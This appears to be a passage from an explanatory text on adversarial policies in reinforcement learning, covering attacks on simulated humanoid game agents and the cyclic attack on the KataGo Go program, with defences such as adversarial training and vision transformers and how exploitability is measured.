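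The attacker controls the opponent and can see what the victim does, but not its weights. As in ATLA, the victim's policy π_v stays fixed while the adversary trains, so it becomes part of the adversary's environment:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here T gives the next state of the two-player game, a_α is the adversary's action, and a_v is the victim's. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and rewarded it only for winning.

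In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86%, although it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either.

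In Sumo Humans, a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than the best normal opponents did.

### A control for mere unfamiliarity

The victims had never trained against an opponent that lies on the ground, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would confuse them. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. These opponents won between 30% and 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games. They conclude that most of the victims can handle unfamiliar observations unless an adversary has optimised those observations.

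The strength of this control varies between the games. In Sumo, a humanoid that exerts no force presumably collapses and loses, whatever the victim does. In Kick and Defend, a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so its wins may be partly due to poor shooting. You Shall Not Pass is the clearest test, because a blocker can fall over without losing and the runner still has to reach the line. The runner reached it more than 99% of the time against the random and motionless blockers.

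Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations of a victim's network during games against a normal opponent, then measured how likely its activations were under that model when it played other opponents. The adversary produced the least likely activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more likely. Since the random opponent almost never won You Shall Not Pass, unusual activations alone can't explain a defeat.

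### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To find out how the adversary wins, the researchers masked the victim by replacing its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left the rest of the victim unchanged. The table gives the blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
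| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner won 99% of games once it could no longer see the adversarial blocker. Hiding the blocker would not have helped the runner if the blocker had been winning by getting in the way, so it wins through what the runner observes.

The test also gives unusually direct evidence that the runner relies on the blocker's position, which helps it against normal blockers but badly hurts it against the adversary. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the position is a useful feature but not a robust one, though here the blocker's legal movements, rather than a pixel budget, limit what the adversary can change. Unlike KMAP, the test also shows that the runner needs this input to play well, since the masked runner does worse against normal blockers.

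Masking removes all the information about the opponent's position at once, so it doesn't show which part misleads the runner, such as the height of the torso or the angle of a leg. It also isn't a practical defence, because a masked runner loses to normal blockers far more often. An ideal decision-maker is never worse off for having more information, since it can ignore what doesn't help, but the runner had not learned when to ignore the blocker.

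Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims become easier to attack as the adversary controls more of their input. The adversary did much worse in a version of Sumo with four-legged robots, where the opponent's position consists of 15 numbers instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, so the smaller number of inputs may not fully explain the result.

### Retraining against one adversary

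The obvious defence is to continue the runner's training against the adversary that beat it. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. When the researchers mixed adversarial and normal blockers in training, the runner kept its protection and forgot less, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten points more than before the extra training.

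They then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had and also beat the original runner, but they won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues find this hopeful because retraining seems to have blocked attacks that only confuse the runner, forcing the adversary to interfere physically.

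These runners were not very capable. A stronger policy might not have had this weakness, and researchers tested that possibility in Go.

### The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

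KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

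The adversary trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then ones with more search.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule about when to pass.

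Wang's group repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The cyclic adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

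The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it can't have beaten KataGo by simply learning to play better Go. Without adaptation, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and used the same strategy himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

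### How the network may misjudge a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer information passes only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could learn to pass running totals from stone to stone. At a stone with one liberty of its own, it would add one to a total of three from the east and pass four to the west.

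This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can keep going round and include the same liberties again. For example, a ring with 6 liberties might appear to have 12 after a second lap, which would make a group in danger seem safe. Large rings probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so self-play does little to train the network to use a better method.

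As evidence, Wu reports that KataGo's error consistently disappears when he edits the board to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. He was a little over 70% confident that the account is broadly correct.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two boards that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete on one board and broken on the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Adversarial training changed the same channels in much the same way. Researchers can look for the error in those channels, but the comparison doesn't establish what they compute. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which examines Leela Zero, raises the liberties of large circular groups as a problem for further work.

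### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting a Go program.

Wu had already started on the first. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions with a ring on the board, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the network, playing without search, beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But Wang's group trained that adversary further, and it started winning again. Tseng's group then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo.

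Their second defence alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the program trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved program.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. If passing information between neighbouring points caused the weakness, this network might not have it. Tseng's group estimate that the transformer with 32,768 visits plays at the level of top human professionals.

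The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, ring positions | Original cyclic | No search | 6% |
| | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
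| KataGo December 2023, ring positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, ring positions | New cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
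| | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer, trained by self-play alone, lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it. Both forms of adversarial training protected the program against the attacks it had trained on, but each failed against a later adversary. Adversarial training can therefore protect a policy from a known opponent yet leave it vulnerable to a new one, even one that uses almost the same trick. After nine rounds, all the adversaries still captured rings, but they varied the ring's size, its place on the board and the stones inside it. A human player would find these variations about equally easy to answer, but the program's defence against one did not reliably carry over to the others.

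The gift adversary exploits a different weakness. It arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, prevents this. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that the same shape is usually harmless in real games because the moves are played in a different order. When he changed the superko rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same. KataGo receives the rule as an input but has apparently learned to ignore it here, much as the CoinRun agent ignored the coin.

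The vision transformer's failure counts against part of Wu's explanation, since that network doesn't have to pass totals between neighbours. His other point, that rings are too rare in self-play, still fits the result. Architecture may nevertheless affect how severe the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million human games, then played both against the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet, which also predicted more accurately which stones would survive.

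Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and good results against an existing adversary are weak evidence of robustness to a new one. The pure transformer, for example, lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary but 78% after that adversary was trained further.

### Whether broader training would close the gap

A supporter of adversarial training can reply that these programs didn't get enough of it. Nine adversaries are few, and all were trained by the same method, starting from related networks. Gleave and colleagues had already proposed training against a growing and varied population of opponents. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Unlike the classification task of Tsipras and colleagues, Go has no built-in conflict between playing well and playing robustly, so nothing rules out a robust program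 in principle.

Some evidence supports this reply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In their nine rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the defence. The final program was also harder to beat when it searched more. The fresh adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but stalled at 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues likewise needed more compute for each point of win rate against adversarially trained versions of KataGo than against the undefended one. They think that much more adversarial training might make attacks require too much compute to be practical.

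Attacks still took relatively little compute, however. The fresh adversary used less than 5% of the program's training compute, and it learned to beat the program at low search sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. The adversary from the last round used 26% and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* suggest why extensive training achieved so little. Fights around a ring differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring, the number of liberties each group has, and whether the group inside can survive. Ten such features with two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Once an adversary finds one weakness that wins, its training doesn't push it to find another, so each round covers only a few of these kinds. Self-play explores ordinary fights well enough, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem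 to transfer to fights around rings.

There is also a problem of measurement. A policy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can gain against it beyond what perfect play would allow:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)-V^*_\alpha$$

V_α is the adversary's expected result and V*_α is its result when both sides play perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each a win rate of 50%, so an adversary that wins 97% of its games shows an exploitability of at least 0.47. A failed attack does not give an upper bound on exploitability, because a better search might have found a stronger opponent. For example, the stalled adversary at 4,096 visits won 4% of its games, but the adversary from the last round beat the same program far more often with much more search.

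Broader training would therefore need attacks that are more varied and take less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where an agent fails and does not require training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. MAESTRO, a related method, chooses opponents and environments together during training, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments. Both address the limits that Tseng and colleagues ran into, but finding more failures helps only if training on them also prevents failures the search missed.

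Outside games with a winner and a loser, an adversary can do harm too easily. If two robots have to carry a table together, a partner trained to make the task fail will just drop its end, and the other robot will learn nothing from this. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) excludes such sabotage by requiring the adversary to play in a way that would be optimal with some possible partner. For example, the adversary might insist on the left-hand door, which would suit a partner that also goes left, and the other robot then has to learn to adapt. The paper reports that this restriction lets several existing adversarial methods work in cooperative tasks and improve the agents' robustness.
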